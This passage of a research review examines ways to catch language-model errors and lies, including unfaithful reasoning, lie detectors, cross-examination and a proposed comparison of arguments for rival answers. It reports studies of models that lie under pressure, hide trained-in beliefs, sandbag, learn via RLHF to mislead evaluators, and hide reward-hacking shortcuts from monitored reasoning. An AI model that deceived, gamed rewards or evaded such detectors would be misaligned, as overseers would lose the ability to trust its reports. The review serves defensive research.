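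The experiment covered 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model's errors matched its general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The table gives the rates of unfaithful pairs for ten of the models and settings.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
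|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Models that reasoned at length usually did better, but more reasoning did not always help. With the larger reasoning limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered some questions it had declined with the smaller one, and invented reasons for "yes" or "no".

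Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern post-hoc rationalization, in which the model leans towards an answer and then constructs reasons for it. They acknowledge that changing the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls. But a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations could predict much of the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" before it began to reason. At the best position, the probe accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in this lean between types of question.

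Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the models rationalized through inconsistent facts alone in a median of 52% of those pairs, such as by giving two different release dates for the same film. If the argument for one answer dates a film to 1994 and the argument for its rival dates it to 1997, a judge who knows nothing about the film can still see that at least one argument contains a false claim. The judge can't tell which date is wrong, so the contradiction is a reason to look up the date before trusting either argument. In a median of 18% of pairs, the model kept its facts and changed its line of argument. A judge who scores each argument separately could miss this, which is another reason to show them together.

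### Unfaithful arguments as evidence

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) studied models' explanations for wrong answers whose cause was known. Six small open models answered a question, read six lines asserting a wrong answer with no named source, and answered again. When a model gave up a right answer, Hu and Qu asked it to justify the new one. A model judge found that 95.0% of these justifications cited the content of the question, while only 1.4% acknowledged that the model had reconsidered. The test was exploratory, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human reader.

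These explanations are a poor guide to why the models changed their answers. Hu and Qu did not test whether they are also poor evidence about the correct answers. The models had answered correctly before the interruption, so in a fresh conversation they might well make a stronger case for the original answer than for the new one. Comparing the two cases would be a good test of the strength gap, because the experimenter knows what caused the error.

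An argument can contain good evidence even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. For instance, the date when Jefferson took office counts against Monroe whatever led the model to cite it. Conversely, "I chose B because the text above repeated B six times" may be faithful to how the model chose, but it gives no reason to believe B.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can be faithful even if a model produces it after reaching a conclusion, and unfaithful even if the model produces it before. Faithfulness is hard to test, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of their own answers. The strength gap avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the arguments to be faithful.

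Unfaithful reasoning might still be a warning sign of error. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that it was more likely on questions where the model's belief was weak. The model may also tend to get those questions wrong, but measuring its confidence directly would be simpler than testing whether its explanation is faithful.

A model can give a bad argument for a correct answer. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model recognised that this step was invalid. A judge should give the argument a low score, but the answer, n = 1, was correct. Arcuschin and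 colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

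## Deliberate falsehoods and training against the check

Some false answers are not mistakes, because the model gives the right answer when asked in a different way. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls such an answer a lie, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In one of the paper's role-plays, GPT-3.5 plays a pet shop salesperson and is told that a certain breed of dog often develops health problems. When a buyer asks about these problems, the model replies that the breed is known for its "longevity and robust health".

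As with any deliberate falsehood, the strength gap would expose this one only if the model argued honestly for the answer it rejected. Its instructions contain the evidence it would need to argue that the breed is unhealthy.

A user who controls the prompt can check more easily by asking the question again in a fresh conversation without the sales role. That doesn't help a customer of a shop whose chatbot has hidden instructions. It also doesn't help if the falsehood comes from the model's training, because the falsehood will then reappear in every conversation. Comparing arguments would be most valuable in these two situations.

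It is often hard to tell whether a model knows that its answer is false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples by asking models questions neutrally and then again under pressure to answer falsely. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, it changed about a quarter of them. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it and then give a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may have no access to what caused its choice, and so may be making up a reason without hiding anything. If so, nothing would lead it to argue badly for the right option, and the strength gap might still reveal the error.

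### Unrelated follow-up questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues detect lies by asking the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer, each in a separate copy of the conversation. Some are about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some are factual (whether Venezuela is in Asia), and some have no clear answer, such as a question in an invented language. A simple statistical classifier, fitted to lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then uses only the replies to estimate the probability that the original answer was a lie.

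| Lies in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 told to lie, on new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Role-plays with a motive to lie but no instruction | 0.76 |
| Wrong answers after examples in which "A" was always right | 0.69 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The detector did best on lies the model was instructed to tell and worst on those it produced without instruction. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the words raised the last two figures to 0.77 and 0.74. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never answered that it had. When follow-up questions challenged its lies, it reaffirmed them in more than 80% of cases.

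In the last two settings, including the model's explanation of its answer made the detector less accurate. This is a minor reason for caution about any method that relies on a model's written defence of a false answer, although the detector did not evaluate the explanations as arguments.

The detector also fails to flag honest errors. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It responds to how the model is behaving in the conversation rather than to whether the statement is true, so a user who also wants to catch slips and misconceptions needs a second method.

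### Cross-examination

A more direct approach is to question the model about its claim. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The two can be copies of the same model with different prompts. For example, an examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim. The reply also supplied a rival answer, which an open question doesn't provide.

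On TriviaQA, ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times and took a majority vote. It rejected 81% of the false claims, and 84.5% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18% of the false claims.

Those claims were ordinary errors. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues told the models to produce false answers. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these, depending on the dataset, and GPT-3 rejected 76% to 99%. An examiner could score 100% on this test by rejecting everything, since every claim in it was false, but ChatGPT's figures on TriviaQA imply that it rejected only about 4% of the true claims.

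However, the examiner probably had an easy task, because during the examination the prompt told the examinee only to answer questions about its claim. A model that keeps defending its lie, as GPT-3.5 often did in Pacchiardi and colleagues' tests, would give the examiner fewer contradictions to find.

Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one other wrong answer during the examination. They suggest that the examinee held false beliefs that were consistent with one another. Cross-examination, like the strength gap, can therefore miss misconceptions.

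### Lie detectors on newer models

The most thorough retest comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on prompted and trained-in lies. They prompted 31 open-weight models to lie by giving them trivia questions with instructions or pressure to answer falsely. To test trained-in lies, they built 13 models that each had a hidden belief or habit and denied it when asked. One of these models underperformed on mathematics questions in English.

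Cooney and colleagues checked that these models believed the opposite of what they claimed. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and the researchers found little evidence of such beliefs in seven earlier families of test models. Their own models stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning, and some also acted on it in unrelated tasks. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

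The table shows the median results for three of the detectors. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
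| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The fourth detector, a model that reads the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the lies instilled by training. That figure overstates how well the detector works, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

Training explains only part of the drop. The unrelated questions and the probe on the answer also did poorly when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so they seem to generalise badly to that sort of lie either way. Part of the loss in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds. The two probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers.

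Hopkins and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to recognise lies. Training raised the AUROC of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it had practised on, but it scored only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without this training when asked whether the response was a lie. Some of these prompts included the instructions that had pressured the model to lie, which makes the lie easier to spot. Models did better when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" than when it was about themselves, which is another reason not to tell the judge who wrote a justification.

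A test can also make a detector look much better than it is. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors that look for deliberate underperformance in a model's text in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. One detector caught 89% of deceptive responses when different models had written the honest and deceptive text, but only 2% when the same model had written both, because it had learned to recognise the models. To avoid this problem, a test of the strength gap should have one model write all the justifications, as T³ does.

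### The missing comparison

No published study appears to detect lies by comparing a model's argument for the false answer it gave with its argument for the true one. None of Cooney and colleagues' four detectors makes this comparison, and neither cross-examination nor asking unrelated questions requires the model to defend an alternative. Carro and colleagues ran similar experiments, in which debaters argued for and against their own views, but the questions had no agreed answers.

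The French translation gives some reason for hope, because the model denied its belief about the user's gender when asked directly but revealed it in a task that depended on that gender. Instructing the model to argue for a rejected answer might also reveal the belief, or the model might extend its denial to the argument. Cooney and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test this by having each model argue both that it has the hidden belief and that it doesn't.

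### Training on arguments for a fixed answer

Further training can change how well the strength gap works on a given model. Some training methods give a model practice in rationalization. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model reason its way to an answer and kept the reasoning if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on the successful reasoning, with the hints removed, and repeated the process.

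*STaR* trains a model only on reasoning that ends in the correct answer, so it does not teach the model to defend false answers. But a bad argument that reaches the right answer can still get into the training data. The model also practices writing fluent arguments for answers it did not reach by itself. That practice might improve its justifications for true answers, make its justifications for false answers more convincing, or both. *STaR* was designed to raise accuracy and does not settle which of these happens.

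The evidence is clearer when the reward depends on people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small Llama model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice. The reward came from a second model that imitated human judgments. One version learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from people's general preferences between chatbot replies. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a separate programming experiment, they rewarded passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code.

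| Reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Simple tests of code | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The table covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the set of errors can't explain the increase. Earlier comparisons of justifications before and after preference training lacked this control.

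Leniency can't explain the whole effect either. Under the reward based on verdicts, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Any gain from accepting more right answers was smaller than the loss from accepting more wrong ones.

Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through an argument, or cited evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more believable and its fallacies were harder to spot. In one case it supported a wrong answer about journal publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

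This training removed some of the flaws that would lower a wrong answer's justification strength. But the evaluators saw an argument for only one answer, so the result does not show that the strength gap would disappear. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive arguments misled judges who heard a single adviser but helped judges who heard both sides of a debate. Repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment with arguments for both options would show whether the gap survives such training, but nobody has done this.

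Lie detectors may not catch the errors that this check misses. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that was almost perfect (an AUROC of 0.993) at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own model. This may be because their model had learned to write programs that pass people's tests without representing those programs as wrong, so there was no lie to detect.

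### Training for arguments that a weaker model can check

Training can also push in the other direction. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models at OpenAI to write solutions that a smaller model could check. Their method repeats two steps on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. A small *verifier* learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
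2. A larger *prover* learns to write solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, the reward is for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The reward depends more on whether the solution fits the prover's role than on how convincing it is. The helpful prover earns more for a right solution that the verifier scores at 0.3 than for a wrong one scored at 0.95. Between two right solutions, the prover earns more for the one with the higher score. The reward in Wen and colleagues' experiments had no such safeguard, because it depended only on imitated human approval or two simple tests.

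Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover had been trained to convince only the small verifier. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions harder to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

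People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose flaws grew subtler. This matters for the strength gap because an instruction to justify a wrong option resembles the sneaky role more than the helpful one. The training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that can argue well for errors. The gap would then depend on the verifier, which was trained on such arguments, and a judge without that training might do worse than before.

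The method has not been shown to work on questions whose answers nobody knows, because both steps need known answers. The verifier also received only one solution at a time. Training it to compare a right and a wrong argument for the same question would be closer to what the strength gap requires.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut is a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

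During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

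Someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. The penalty weakened the signal, but the reasoning still revealed most shortcuts. Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of training any released model.

### Rewarding a large strength gap

A developer might reward a model for large strength gaps, hoping it will learn to choose answers it can defend. The gap would widen if the model chose better answers, but also if it wrote better arguments for whatever it chose or worse arguments for everything else. The reward can't distinguish between these changes unless it also depends on whether the chosen answer is correct.

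The average gap could be a misleading measure of whether training worked, as an invented example shows. In the earlier model of the gap, right answers averaged 0.30 and wrong ones 0.10, the AUROC was about 0.76, and a threshold of 0.20 flagged 69% of the errors. Suppose training raises the averages to 0.60 and 0.55, with the same spread, and the language model still gets 90% of questions right. The overall average more than doubles, from 0.28 to about 0.60, but the AUROC falls to 0.57 and the same threshold flags only 4% of the errors.

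Google's run suggests that this risk is real, because the penalty changed what the model wrote without making it take fewer shortcuts. Rewarding the gap might not have the same effect, because the penalty discouraged certain statements in the model's reasoning, whereas the reward would apply to arguments the model writes on request. A good judge might also catch a deliberately weak argument, particularly one with knowledge of the subject.

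Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector made models honest under some conditions and taught them to evade the detector under others. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found less undetected deception in larger models, but the detector became unreliable when the models' training data differed from its own.

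Until someone tests the strength gap in this way, using it only to check answers is safer than including it in the reward. A developer who does train on it should measure its AUROC on held-out questions with known answers, before and after training.
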